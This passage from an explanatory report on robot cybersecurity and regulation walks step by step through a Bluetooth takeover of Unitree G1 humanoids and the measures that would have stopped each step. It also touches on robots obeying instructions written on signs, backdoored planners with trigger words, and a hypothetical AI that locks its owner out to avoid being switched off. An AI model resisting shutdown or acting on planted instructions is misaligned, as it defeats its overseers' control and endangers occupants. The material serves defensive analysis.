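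Kirschgens and colleagues cite accidents to show what robots can do. American records list at least 33 workplace deaths and injuries from industrial robots over about 30 years, and another study linked at least 144 deaths to surgical robots between 2000 and 2013. In 2016 a 300-pound (136-kilogram) security robot in a Californian shopping centre knocked down a 16-month-old child and kept moving, though the child wasn't seriously hurt. Nobody attributes these cases to hackers, and ordinary cars kill far more people, so the figures show only that robots can injure people.

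A robot can also carry its sensors through a home. *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (Denning, Matuszek and colleagues, 2009) tested three robots that were already on sale. One of them, the Rovio, was essentially a webcam on wheels that its owner steered over the internet. Someone who points a fixed camera at the front door knows that it will never film the bedroom. With a Rovio, they would have to keep the bedroom door shut, and with a humanoid that can turn a handle, they would have to lock it.

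The most important difference is the range of harmful things one machine can do. Vermeer and colleagues write that a hacked Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and they conclude that general-purpose robots are riskier than specialised ones. But both machines are robots, so the comparison is evidence against treating all robots as one class of risk.

Humanlike robots may also be dangerous because people trust them, but there is little evidence for this. *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, a paper on attacks on robots, cites an experiment by Serena Booth and colleagues in which many students were willing to help an unknown robot into their dormitories. Afroze and colleagues cite the same experiment to support nearly the opposite claim, that people are sceptical about letting unknown robots into their living spaces. Booth and colleagues use the word "overtrust"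 in their title, which favours the first reading.

Neither account shows that a human shape increases trust, and Afroze and colleagues note that humanoids make some people feel threatened. Habit may matter more than shape. Marta might stand beside a robot holding a knife because it has sliced apples safely every day for a year, whereas she has no reason to stand that close to a moving car.

### The same flaw in four machines

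Suppose that Jonas owns a security camera, a robot vacuum cleaner, a car and a humanoid robot, and that one factory password gives a stranger full control of all four.

| Machine | What the intruder could see | What the intruder could move | Whom the intruder could injure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The room it faces, and who is at home | Nothing, or only the lens | Nobody directly |
| Vacuum cleaner | A floor-level view of every room it can enter, and a map of the home | The machine itself and light objects in its way | Someone who trips over it |
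| Car | Its position and regular routes, and whatever any cameras show | The whole car, if the intruder can reach the brakes and steering | People in the car and on the road |
| Humanoid | Any room it can walk into, and the insides of drawers and cupboards | Its own body and whatever it can lift, such as a knife or a kettle | Anyone in the home, by a blow, a cut, a burn or tampered medicine |

Kinetic energy, which is half an object's mass times the square of its speed, gives a rough comparison of how hard the machines can hit. This comparison assumes a 4-kilogram vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second, a 41-kilogram humanoid (the weight of the G1) walking at 1.5 metres per second, and a 2,000-kilogram car travelling at 30 metres per second.

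- The vacuum cleaner has about 0.2 joules of energy.
- The humanoid has about 46 joules, roughly 250 times as much.
- The car has 900,000 joules, nearly 20,000 times as much as the humanoid.

Comparing force alone would put nearly all the attention on the car and leave out what the humanoid can do with the objects it handles. Tipping a kettle, turning on a gas tap or putting the wrong tablets in a pillbox takes very little energy. An intruder who controls the car also has to wait until somebody drives it or stands near it, while the humanoid is in the flat when Jonas is asleep.

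### A million cameras against ten thousand humanoids

A machine's danger to one household doesn't determine its danger to a country, because there are far more cameras than humanoids. One way to compare them is to multiply three quantities:

expected harm = devices reachable × chance of attack × harm per attacked device

All the numbers in this table are invented. The harm is in euros per year, with a serious injury counted as €1 million.

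| Case | Devices reachable | Chance of attack | Devices attacked | Harm per attacked device | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in a botnet | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 | €20 | €1,000,000 |
| Humanoids, spying and pranks only | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | €2,000 | €200,000 |
| Humanoids, one attack in 100 also injures someone seriously | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | €12,000 | €1,200,000 |
| Many more humanoids, spying and pranks only | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | €2,000 | €20,000,000 |

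In the first comparison, the cameras do five times as much harm in total as the humanoids. Each hijacked humanoid does a hundred times as much harm as a hijacked camera, but attackers hijack 500 times as many cameras. The humanoids do more harm in total only if the average harm per hijacked humanoid is above €10,000, and a single serious injury among the 100 attacks is enough for that. Even without injuries, the humanoids do more harm than the cameras once there are more than 50,000 humanoids.

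The second row is probably closest to the present situation, since there are few humanoids and no publicly known criminal attacks on them. On these assumptions, someone who wanted to reduce harm this year would start with the cameras. That would change if humanoids sold as well as their makers hope, or if attackers began to use them for violence.

The formula has some weaknesses. It treats the harm from each device as separate, but taking a website offline can require 100,000 cameras acting together, while a humanoid can hurt someone on its own. The formula also ignores who is harmed. The owner of a camera in a botnet may never notice the attack, because it takes down somebody else's website, but the people a humanoid injures are likely to be its owner's family and guests.

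The average risk also doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. If each of 10,000 humanoids has a 1 per cent chance of being hijacked in a given year, intruders might hijack about 100 separate robots every year. Or all 10,000 might share one flaw, with a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody uses it to hijack them all on the same night. Both cases average 100 hijacked robots a year, but hospitals and police could cope with the first much more easily. Mirai and the recalled cars suggest that shared flaws are normal, because makers put the same software into every copy of a product.

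### Whether rebellion needs a robot

An AI system could act against people through any equipment it can control. The rogue agents in RAND's exercise attacked water and power supplies as well as robots, and the software agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 had no bodies.

A body would make loss of control worse, as Vermeer and colleagues argue, but wouldn't cause it. Giving arms to an AI system that has no tendency to work around people who try to stop it wouldn't make it rebel, though a hijacker could still use the arms. The danger from a system with that tendency depends on everything it can control, and it could harm more people through a city's water pumps than through one humanoid robot.

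Suppose an AI system on a remote server controls the heating, lights and front-door lock in Jonas's flat, and its maker trained it to keep the rooms at a steady temperature. Jonas wants to turn it off. If the system predicted this and locked him out, it would meet the same test for rebellion as a robot that dodges his hand, because it would be adapting to his attempt to stop it.

Once inside, however, Jonas could cut the power at the fuse box, which has no network link. A humanoid could stand in front of the fuse box or switch the power back on. A robot body lets an AI system reach things that aren't on a network, including plugs, manual valves and people. People would use these same things to regain control. For now, connected equipment probably offers such a system more opportunities than robots do, because there is much more of it.

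Misaligned controllers are a problem in fewer kinds of device. A robot with one can injure Marta while putting away plates, without breaking into anything or trying to escape. Self-driving cars carry the same risk because their software also turns a badly chosen goal directly into movement. A camera carries it only if another machine acts on its pictures.

### Shared risks and real differences

The security flaws, the ways attackers get in and the ability of an attack to spread are common to all connected devices, so an expert in camera or car security would know a great deal about how to protect a robot. Misalignment is also common to them, because it depends on the AI system and not on the machine it controls.

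Robots differ from other connected devices in degree when it comes to force, movement through private rooms and the loss of safety functions. These traits don't set robots apart as a group, because a car has more force than any humanoid and a robot vacuum cleaner has hardly any. Trust probably also differs in degree, though the evidence is too weak to say how much a human shape adds to it.

Some robots can handle almost any object, and this ability comes closest to making them different in kind from other connected devices. A maker can list most of the ways a hijacked vacuum cleaner might hurt someone, but can't do this for a humanoid like Jonas's, because the possible harms depend on what is in the kitchen. Marta adds to them, for example, when she puts a pan of oil on the stove.

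## Why security specialists and lawyers are asked to act before deployment

Nobody can list every harm a hijacked humanoid might do, so security specialists try to make hijacking difficult, and lawyers decide who must prevent it and who pays if it happens anyway. Many people who study robots want both professions to act before makers deploy robots in large numbers. Others warn that early rules could be designed for the wrong machines and keep useful ones off the market.

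### From roboethics to robot law

In January 2004 the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio organised a symposium in Sanremo on roboethics, the ethics of designing, building and using robots. A 2006 workshop in Genoa produced a roadmap for the new field.

In *Even Angels Need the Rules*, a 2016 conference paper, the legal scholar Pagallo argues that ethics alone is not enough, because legal questions would remain even if everyone agreed on how a robot should behave. He imagines a company that relies on a robot's advice and ends in a fraudulent bankruptcy. If none of the human directors meant to defraud anyone, a court might be unable to convict anybody of fraud. Even if ethicists agree that this outcome is wrong, lawyers are needed to work out whether the law has a gap.

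French lawmakers held a hearing on robots and the law on 10 December 2015. The chair of the National Assembly's law committee had asked for advice because robots were spreading quickly into industry, medicine, transport and care. *Les robots et la loi* ("Robots and the law") is the published record (Le Déaut and Sido, 2016). The speakers included robotics researchers, law lecturers, an insurer and a surgeon, but the programme listed no computer security specialist. Jean-Pierre Merlet, a robotics researcher, warned the audience about hacking. He said he could probably collect about ten of their bank card numbers with his phone, and had collected about thirty from a room of fifty people the day before.

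A year later the gendarmerie, a French police force with military status, brought lawyers and security specialists closer together. The research centre of its officers' school and an association for robot law held a conference in December 2016, then continued the discussion at a cybersecurity forum in Lille. *Le droit des robots* ("Robot law", 2017), a special issue of the force's journal, the *Revue de la gendarmerie nationale*, collects contributions from both events on topics ranging from liability for robots to roadside checks on connected cars. The gendarmerie neither endorses nor rejects the opinions in it.

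The computer scientist Jean Donio fears that robots will become the masters of a useless human race, and he wants a legal "rampart" together with technical controls. Little evidence supports his forecast, but his remedy follows the usual division of work between lawyers and security specialists. In the same issue, the psychiatrist Tisseron describes a more ordinary problem. He writes that people completely control a hammer or a car they buy, but when they buy a robot, they don't know how its maker programmed it or whether a hacker will one day turn it against them.

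### How the two professions depend on each other

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the work as a pyramid. At the base, engineers design a robot that is safe around people and moves somewhere harmless if it starts to fail. In the middle, security measures make the robot hard to hack or tamper with. At the top, laws, standards and liability rules give makers and users a reason to do the work in the lower two layers.

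Both professions are needed. A security specialist can tell the maker of Jonas's robot to give every robot its own encryption key. If the maker ignores this advice to save a little money, it may never have to pay for Marta's injury unless a law makes it responsible. A judge can order the maker to compensate her, but can't block a stranger's radio command. To decide whether the maker was careless, the judge will need a specialist to explain what a careful maker would have done.

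Insurers depend on both security specialists and lawyers. Stéphane Pénet, who represented French insurance companies at the hearing, said that insurers stay away when liability becomes unpredictable. He wanted common technical standards and a "black box" recorder in driverless cars to make it easier to find out who was responsible for an accident. Engineers have to build the recorder into the car so that lawyers can use its data.

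### Why early changes are cheaper

Vermeer and colleagues argue for early action by comparing robots with older cyber-physical systems. Owners of factory equipment often connected control systems to networks, though the systems had not been designed for it. Robots and their controlling AI are still being developed together, so makers can plan for security from the start. Vermeer and colleagues think it is still "relatively easy and inexpensive" to change designs and standards, and that this will become harder as robots spread and people get used to them. They don't want governments to wait for a catastrophe or a near miss.

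They give no figures for the cost of a late change. Their description of the industry as young also fits humanoids better than robots in general, since the early period is probably over for robot vacuum cleaners.

Tisseron told the French hearing that makers routinely put a humanoid's off switch behind its neck, where someone in a wheelchair or a bed can hardly reach it. Moving the switch costs almost nothing while the robot is still a drawing, but once robots are in people's homes, the maker has to open up each one.

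Long service lives make late changes slower as well as more expensive. If a maker sells 10,000 robots a year and corrects a hardware flaw after three years, it has already sold 30,000 flawed robots. If each robot lasts eight years, the last of them will stay in use for another eight years unless the maker recalls them. Software has a similar problem when its developers stop maintaining it before the robot wears out, as happened with the G1's version of ROS 2.

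Some flaws also can't be fixed with a quick patch. If the flaw is in the system that checks updates, the maker has to send the repair through the same system that an attacker can abuse. A language model's failure to separate orders from other text is even harder to fix, because it comes from the way the model works. No update can add a mechanical stop switch to a robot built without one.

The strongest reason to act early is that one flaw can affect a whole fleet. According to Le Déaut and Sido, Tisseron pointed out that robots of the same model learn from a shared server, so they would all make the same mistake in the same situation. He was describing learned behaviour, but the same is true of security flaws. A maker that tests one robot thoroughly before sale can therefore find a problem that would otherwise appear in every home at once.

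Lawyers have a further reason to start early. Judges can often extend civil law to new situations by analogy, but Pagallo notes that criminal law doesn't allow this. A court can punish someone only under an explicit criminal rule, so a law passed after a new kind of harm can't be applied to the first case. This matters less for a simple hijacking, because breaking into a computer is already a crime in many countries, but it could matter more when a robot causes harm that nobody intended.

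Vermeer and colleagues also cite American aviation agencies as proof that dedicated institutions can manage risk, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. But the example is weak evidence for acting early, because the United States created its transport security agency after the attacks of September 2001 and its present aviation regulator after mid-air collisions in the 1950s. Both cases show that governments can build good institutions after a disaster.

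### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, industries and people's habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

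Senator Catherine Procaccia raised the first half of the dilemma at the French hearing, without naming it. Speakers had compared robots with mobile phones and predicted that everything would change within ten years. She replied that nobody ten years earlier had foreseen terrorists' use of social networks, and asked whether lawmakers knew enough about robots to write suitable laws.

Her doubt was reasonable. A French robot law written in 2016 might well have required passwords and a reachable off switch, which would still be useful. But it would hardly have covered a robot dog that obeys instructions written on a sign, because language models didn't yet control robots.

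The other half of the dilemma already appears in robot software. Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids share code that goes back to a university research robot. A decision made in a laboratory, where nobody had to think about a humanoid in Jonas's kitchen, can therefore remain in use after the project it was meant for has ended.

The dilemma suggests looking for measures that will probably be useful however robots develop, and for ways to learn about robots' effects before millions of people own one. It doesn't establish whether acting early is right or wrong.

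### Why some people would wait

Rules can outlast the designs they were written for. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, requires every vehicle to have a driver who is always in control. Sophie Touhadian-Giely, a lawyer at Valeo, a car-parts maker that hoped to sell automated driving systems, told the French hearing that this made it impossible to approve a car whose driver hands over control to a computer. An amendment due in April 2016 would allow some automated systems but keep the requirement for a driver in control. The old rule may have usefully delayed cars that weren't ready, but only by accident, since it was written for ordinary drivers.

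A single law for all robots would fit even worse. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer, told the hearing that factory robots and surgical robots have nothing in common in how they are put on the market. She thought existing law could handle most liability questions, except those about driverless cars. Pénet agreed that general rules on defective products, road accidents and medical treatment already covered many of these questions. Le Déaut and Sido report that the parliamentary office that held the hearing therefore recommended adapting existing laws case by case.

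Under strict liability, someone has to pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong. Pagallo describes a vicious circle in which these rules, when effective, also discourage people from testing robots. Without tests, there is too little data on how often accidents happen and what they cost, so insurers can't set sensible premiums and lawmakers can't judge the risk.

Restrictions on what robots can do have a more direct drawback, because they can remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones. A grip strong enough to lift someone out of the bath is strong enough to break an arm. Vermeer and colleagues, who argue for urgent action, admit that few if any comprehensive restrictions on robots' abilities would avoid endangering economic competitiveness. They want to ban only the most dangerous combinations outright, such as weapons on highly capable civilian robots, and to make most other limits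 depend on where the robot works.

Bans are also hard to enforce. Vermeer and colleagues expect some makers to ignore them and others to follow the wording while defeating the purpose, and there may be too many robots to inspect. Hugues Aubin, who worked on digital projects for the city of Rennes, told the French hearing that people can download plans and build a robot in a community workshop. In that case, there may be no company to inspect.

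These arguments work well against a general robot law and broad limits on strength or movement, but they are much weaker against basic security. Giving each robot its own key takes away nothing Jonas would miss, and it is useful whether the robot has legs, wheels or a single arm. Even Renaud Champion, who represented the robotics industry at the hearing and warned that legislating too early could "break" innovation, suggested that an independent committee might approve robots before sale.

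### Testing first and revising later

Japan has tried to learn about robots before they spread. In November 2003 its government approved a special zone in Fukuoka and Kitakyushu where researchers could test robots among ordinary people under relaxed rules. According to Pagallo, later zones dealt with radio law, privacy, safety and motorway traffic. He recommends such zones as a way to study risky behaviour, including loss of control, without first writing permanent rules for everyone.

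Such a zone is better at revealing accidents than attacks. Residents may show researchers how a robot confuses a child or blocks a pavement, but criminals have no reason to show them how to hack it, so researchers would have to invite hackers as well. A trial with 20 robots also can't show everything that might happen when a million robots receive the same faulty update.

The French parliamentary office wanted something similar, with small-scale, temporary exemptions from existing rules. Its president, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, also asked whether a robot law could copy France's bioethics law, which he called "biodegradable" because it requires parliament to review it after some years. A review lets lawmakers correct a bad rule, but it doesn't repair the robots already sold under it.

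### Whether experts should decide alone

Most of the risk falls on people other than security specialists and lawyers. If a care robot goes wrong, it will probably hurt a patient, a care worker or a visitor, who may have had no say in buying it. In the Revue de la gendarmerie nationale, Tisseron writes that it is urgent not to leave robots only to their makers. He proposes a group that would include sociologists, philosophers, psychologists and representatives of religions as well as researchers and companies.

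Outsiders notice different problems. Besides describing the switch behind the neck, Tisseron told the French hearing that the head of SoftBank's Pepper drops onto its chest when someone turns it off. He thought an elderly owner might feel she was watching her own death and never turn the robot off again. A security review could easily miss this, but an off switch is little use against a hijacker if owners can't bear to press it. Nicolas Huchet, who wears an artificial hand, said that users care most about appearance and then comfort, while engineers concentrate on performance.

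Jacques Hubert, a surgeon, cited a French survey that found 30 serious incidents in 17,000 robotic operations and linked 45 per cent of the incidents to the training of surgeons and their teams. The manufacturer provided all the training on the robot, and Hubert doubted that a company would fail a trainee whose hospital was buying its machines. His example suggests that someone other than the seller should judge whether people are ready to use a robot.

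Tisseron wants education to start in primary school, where children would learn programming and take robots apart. He also wants laws and technical measures, including robots that are easier to switch off. Taking a robot apart may make children less likely to mistake it for a friend and more likely to ask where its data goes.

Education can't replace secure design, however. Jonas could take several courses and still be unable to tell whether his robot shares its encryption key with every other robot of its model. Tisseron himself gives an example of how little a warning can achieve. Robots in some Tokyo hotel rooms sent everything they filmed and recorded to a security control room. A note told the guests this, but they didn't think to unplug the robots and behaved as if the robots weren't there.

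A better answer to the objection is to have the public and the experts make different decisions. Patients and care workers can say which risks they will accept, and whether they can reach a switch or understand an alarm. Specialists can then work out how to meet those requirements. They should also publish their reasons, because makers, security companies and lawyers all have money at stake.

### How reversible is a bad deployment?

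The disagreement about timing depends mostly on whether people could undo a bad deployment. Waiting for better information carries little risk if a maker can repair every robot overnight, although repairs can't reverse any deaths that have already happened. The risk could be very high if the flaw is in the hardware or owners can't do without the robots. The officials and analysts in RAND's exercise doubted that they could shut down only the dangerous machines.

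A simple rule for comparing the costs is to act early if:

cost of acting now < chance of a serious flaw × chance that the measure prevents it × cost of dealing with it later

In an invented example, a maker plans to sell 100,000 robots, and giving each one its own key costs €2 per robot, or €200,000 in total. If the robots share a key instead, the cost of fixing that later includes both the repair and any harm done before it.

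| How the maker would repair the flaw later | Cost of dealing with it later | Chance of a flaw that justifies acting now, if the measure always works | The same, if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change on its own servers | €1 million | 20% | 40% |
| A recall of every robot | €30 million | 0.67% | 1.3% |

If a later repair would be easy, the risk must be fairly high to justify the expense of acting before deployment, but if the repair would need a recall, a risk of about 1 in 150 is enough. Early action is less attractive when foresight is poor, because the measure may address the wrong flaw, and more attractive when the technology is hard to change, because a late repair costs more. A ban on strong hands would also prevent robots from doing some useful work, so the same rule might favour waiting.

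Recent repairs offer evidence both for and against waiting until after deployment to fix flaws. SharkNinja and Unitree each fixed a serious cloud flaw on their own servers, but about half of the robot flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database had no confirmed fix. Confirmation that a fix exists also doesn't show how many robots received it.

Better evidence would include how long robots stay in use, how long makers support them, and what share of serious flaws need new hardware. The most useful figure would be the share of a model's robots running a security update a week, a month and a year after the update is released. Makers whose robots report to their servers could probably calculate this already. If 99 per cent had the update within a week, there would be a good case for leaving flaws that software can repair until after sale. If a third still lacked it after a year, makers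 would need to find many more of those flaws before sale.

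## Security measures and what each would stop

Makers won't find every flaw before sale, so they also need measures that limit the harm from an intruder, a fault or a badly trained controller. No single measure deals with all three. A good encryption key might keep a stranger out of Jonas's robot, but it wouldn't limit the harm from a broken elbow sensor.

### The lower layers of RAND's pyramid

Vermeer and colleagues propose a pyramid of safe design, security and law, whose base layer deals with accidents. A robot should withstand physical damage and programming errors, and after a major fault it should lose its abilities gradually. A robot that can't go on working might wait for collection in a corner of the room or at the side of the road. A person should also monitor the crucial points of any hazardous operation. In Jonas's kitchen, the robot might wait for his confirmation before it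 pours boiling water.

The middle layer covers physical security and cybersecurity. Physical security stops people from sabotaging safety features, attaching dangerous equipment or reaching the control computer directly. Cybersecurity has to counter today's hacking methods and any that artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes possible later.

Vermeer and colleagues also list nine example policies for mobile robots. They note that implementing any of them would require weighing trade-offs carefully, and each has at least one obvious difficulty.

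| Policy | What it should prevent | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in robot controllers, only narrow AI for navigation and the task | Robots that disobey or do forbidden things | Someone has to decide which models count as AGI |
| No AGI may build or download a controller without direct human approval | An AGI that reprograms robots | People may approve a controller they don't understand |
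| No wireless reception except from authorised sources | Hijacking while the robot works | The robot may lose its app and any planner on a distant server |
| Limits on speed, range of motion and torque (turning force) | Injuries and breakages | The robot can do less |
| Software updates only at authorised wired charging stations | Hijacking or a glitch during an update | The charging station becomes a target |
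| An encrypted link for an authorised human controller | A robot that heads into danger while nobody can redirect it | A thief with the controller's login can steer the robot |
| Receivers for "keep away" signals | Collisions, and drones near refineries or aircraft | A prankster with a transmitter could shut robots out |
| Receivers for a safe-shutdown signal | A faulty robot that carries on | A false signal stops a working robot |
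| A beacon that broadcasts location and status | Doubt about whether an approaching robot is harmless | A hijacked robot can broadcast that all is well |

The two restrictions on AGI come closest to addressing rebellion. But Vermeer and colleagues would let an AGI generate the narrow controller, so a badly chosen goal could pass from the AGI into the controller. The person who approved the controller would then have to notice the problem. Ordinary trials might not reveal it, since the tampered planners in the Binghamton experiment behaved normally until somebody used the trigger word.

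### Keys, pairing and signed updates

A key is a secret number that a phone and a robot use to scramble and check their messages. UniPwn, the 2025 attack on Unitree's robots, exploited keys that the robots shared. The factory can avoid shared keys by generating a random key for each robot and storing it in a protected chip. The chip adds little to the price of a humanoid, but the maker also needs a secure way to help owners who lose access.

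The G1 in the 2026 takeover seems to have had its own key, since the attack obtained the key separately for each robot. A computer trying a billion values a second would need around 10²² years to try every possible value of that 128-bit key. Laflamme didn't have to guess, because Unitree's server decrypted the key for him. According to INCIBE, the G1 also stored a fixed 128-bit key in a file that any program on the robot could read.

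Authenticated pairing requires anyone connecting a new phone to prove that they are allowed to control the robot. The simplest way is to press a button on the robot or type in a code that it displays, which a stranger in the stairwell can't do. The G1 accepted some Bluetooth messages from devices that hadn't paired with it, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classes the flaw as a missing check on a critical function. Authenticated pairing would take Jonas a few seconds for each new phone. A button protects less well against visitors, so a robot that works in public would need a locked cover over the button.

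A digital signature lets a robot check that an update came from its maker and that nobody has changed it since. It works in three steps:

1. The maker's computer reduces the update to a short number, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The maker uses a private key, which it never shares, to turn the hash into a signature.
3. The robot uses a matching public key to turn the signature back into a hash. It installs the update only if this agrees with its own hash of the file.

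In an example with small numbers, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. If the hash is 4, the maker raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The robot raises 16 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If an intruder alters the update so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches, and producing a new one requires the private key. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

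Unitree's updates depended on encryption that an attacker could undo, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) classifies the problem as one of built-in cryptographic keys. With ordinary encryption, the key that decrypts an update can also be used to make a false one. If updates were signed, someone who took the robot apart would find only the public key, which can check updates but can't sign them.

Signatures don't help if the maker signs a faulty update or someone steals its private key. A robot should also reject older updates, because a signed version from last year may contain a flaw that has since become public.

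Allowing a robot to run only software signed by its maker can also stop owners from protecting themselves. After UniPwn, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth, but he told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." If the maker went out of business, owners of a robot with this restriction might have no way to repair it.

### Checking the messages inside the robot

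Many robots check who is connecting from outside but accept any message that reaches their internal network. *CVE-2026-27509*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the result in some versions of Unitree's Go2 robot dog. Someone on the same network could send the robot a program, which the robot would assign to a button on its handheld controller. Pressing the button ran the program with root access, even after a restart.

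To prevent this, the maker gives each internal program its own key, which the program uses to attach a short check value to every message. The receiving program ignores messages whose value is wrong. A permissions list limits which messages each program may send, so that a chatbot can't command the joints. Each message also carries a counter, so that an intruder can't record a genuine command and send it again later.

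These checks take time, and a walking robot has little to spare. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily article on China's new humanoid standards, reports that the control loop for each joint should take no more than 1 millisecond. As an invented example, suppose each check takes 0.02 milliseconds. Checking ten separate messages in each loop would use a fifth of the available time, and combining the ten commands into one message would reduce that to a fiftieth.

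Authentication also can't show whether an intruder has taken over the program that sent a message. Surve and colleagues therefore want each internal connection to also check that commands are within safe bounds and keep a record of them. About a third of the studies they reviewed dealt with internal messaging. Tested defences for the point where people talk to robots were scarce, which is a concern for robots that act on signs and voice commands.

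### Limits that an intruder can't switch off

A separate safety controller is a small computer between the main computer and the motors. It compares every speed, angle and force with a fixed limit and reduces or cuts the power when a command exceeds that limit. It has no network connection. The main computer can't change the limits; a technician has to do that in person. The controller's program can be short enough for testers to examine thoroughly.

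Limits in ordinary software are much weaker. According to CCC, which organises the Chaos Communication Congress, the speakers in the *Skynet Starter Kit* talk altered Unitree's software and unlocked movements the company had blocked on consumer models.

A separate controller requires extra hardware and can make only crude checks. It can stop an arm that swings too fast, but it can't distinguish pouring water into a mug from pouring it onto Marta's hand.

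A maker can also build limits into a robot's body, for example with weaker motors, padding, or a clutch that slips when the arm meets resistance. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of housekeeping robots, and the grip and range of motion of robots that lift elderly people. The Chinese standards recommend that humanoids move no faster than 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed a 41-kilogram humanoid has about 5 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a ninth of its energy at 1.5 metres per second.

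But under the same standards, humanoids should be able to walk at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground, so the lower speed limit has to come from software or a safety controller. An intruder who removed it could quadruple the robot's kinetic energy. Slower motors would prevent this, but the robot would then be just as slow in an empty corridor.

An emergency stop can work without software if a switch cuts power to the motors. This works on a factory arm with brakes, but it can make a humanoid fall over. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a draft standard, covers robots that must balance actively and could become unstable without power. If a 41-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops 0.6 metres, the fall releases about 240 joules, five times the robot's kinetic energy when walking at 1.5 metres per second.

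The robot could sit down before cutting the power, but an intruder may control the software it uses to sit down. An electronic timer with no software could solve this. Pressing the button would start the timer and tell the robot to sit down, and the timer would cut the power after two seconds whatever the robot did. Marta might still have to jump out of the way if the robot fell, so a wheeled base or joints that lock without power would be safer.

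### Leaving things out, and inviting testers in

Under the principle of least functionality, a system has only the capabilities its task needs. Vermeer and colleagues would apply it to sensors, motor strength and computing power, and leave arms off a robot that has nothing to pick up. Regulators would expect a reason for each extra capability. Vermeer and colleagues would also vary the restrictions by setting, allowing robot vacuum cleaners in homes and offices with few restrictions, adding rules for a military base and banning them from the Oval Office.

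Least functionality is easy to apply when few owners use the feature being left out. Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with a remote access service that, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), let anyone spy on customers around the world. Leaving out the service would have avoided the flaw, and probably few owners would have noticed. The principle is much harder to apply to a humanoid's hands, because people buy humanoids to do tasks nobody listed in advance.

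Before sale, an independent tester can attack the finished robot together with its phone app and cloud service. Surve and colleagues cite earlier tests that found 114 security problems in 15 robot platforms, an average of nearly eight each.

The cost per robot depends heavily on how many the maker sells. If a test takes 60 working days at €1,000 a day (invented figures), it costs €60,000. That is 60 cents per robot for a maker that sells 100,000, but €120 per robot for one that sells 500. The maker would also have to repeat some of the work after major updates. Even if the tester finds nothing, the robot may still have flaws that another tester or a longer test would find.

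### The G1 takeover, link by link

Laflamme's Bluetooth attack on the G1 depended on several flaws in sequence. Paganini describes each flaw in enough detail to identify a measure that would have stopped it.

| Link | What went wrong | What would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot sends a stranger its encrypted key | Bluetooth accepted the request without pairing | Authenticated pairing |
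| Unitree's server decrypts the key | The server didn't check who owned the robot | An ownership check, which Unitree has since added |
| The robot joins the stranger's Wi-Fi | A set-up program treated part of an overlong password as settings | Stricter checks on input, or a button press before the robot changes network |
| The stranger learns where a program sits in memory | The chatbot accepted uploaded files almost unchecked | Authenticated internal messages, or no upload feature |
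| The stranger gains root access | The Bluetooth program wrote past the end of its memory and had full rights over the computer | Safer programming, and fewer rights for that program |
| The stranger can switch off collision detection | The hijacked computer controlled it | A separate safety controller |
| The robot attacks a second G1 | The second robot has the same flaws | Authenticated pairing on the second robot |

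The right-hand column omits two of the best-known measures, signed updates and a separate key for each robot. Signed updates wouldn't have helped because the attack didn't use an update, and the G1 apparently already had its own key. Several of the safeguards the robot lacked are ordinary good programming practices that any web company would expect of its staff.

Unitree blocked one step of the attack with a server-side change, but The Hacker News reports that owners could still recover their own robots' keys. Someone who sold or rented out a G1 might therefore still have a working key, unless the robot got a new key when it changed hands.

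Breaking several links is safer than breaking just one. If three measures each fail one time in five, independently of each other, all three fail together one time in 125. In practice they fail together more often than that, because a team in a hurry tends to make several mistakes in the same product.

### Which measures help when there is no intruder

The blow to Marta's shoulder could have come from a malfunction, misalignment, a hijacker or Jonas. The measures differ widely in how many of these causes they guard against.

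| Measure | Malfunction | Misalignment | Hijacking | Owner misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different key for every robot | No help | No help | Stops one extracted key from opening every robot | No help |
| Authenticated pairing | No help | No help | Keeps out strangers nearby | No help, since the owner can pair |
| Signed updates | Catch a damaged file, but not a faulty update | No help | Stop altered updates | Block altered software |
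| Authenticated internal messages | Catch garbled messages | Little help | Limit how far an intruder gets | Little help |
| Separate safety controller | Stops movements beyond its limits | Same | Same, unless the intruder can open the robot | Same, unless the owner opens the robot |
| Physical limits on speed and force | Reduce the injury | Same | Same | Same |
| Emergency stop without software | Works if someone can reach it | Works unless the robot avoids the person | Works unless the intruder keeps the robot away | Works if someone else presses it |
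| Least functionality | Fewer parts to fail | Fewer ways to do harm | Fewer ways in, and less to do once inside | Fewer ways to do harm |
| Independent testing | Finds many faults | Finds some, if testers try unusual situations | Finds familiar kinds of flaw | Little help |

Keys and signatures are nearly useless when a robot acts harmfully without an intruder. The safety controller, the physical limits, the stop and least functionality can all help whatever the cause, even when a stranger misleads the robot with a sign and never touches its software. They also work when nobody knows the cause, and Marta usually won't know it. Because they limit good behaviour as much as bad, they tend to be the more expensive measures for the maker.

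None of these security measures corrects a badly chosen goal. Correcting the goal requires better training, or a second AI model that checks plans, as PROTEA does. A safety controller would slow a misaligned robot down, but the robot would still take the shortest path past Marta's shoulder.

### When measures get in each other's way

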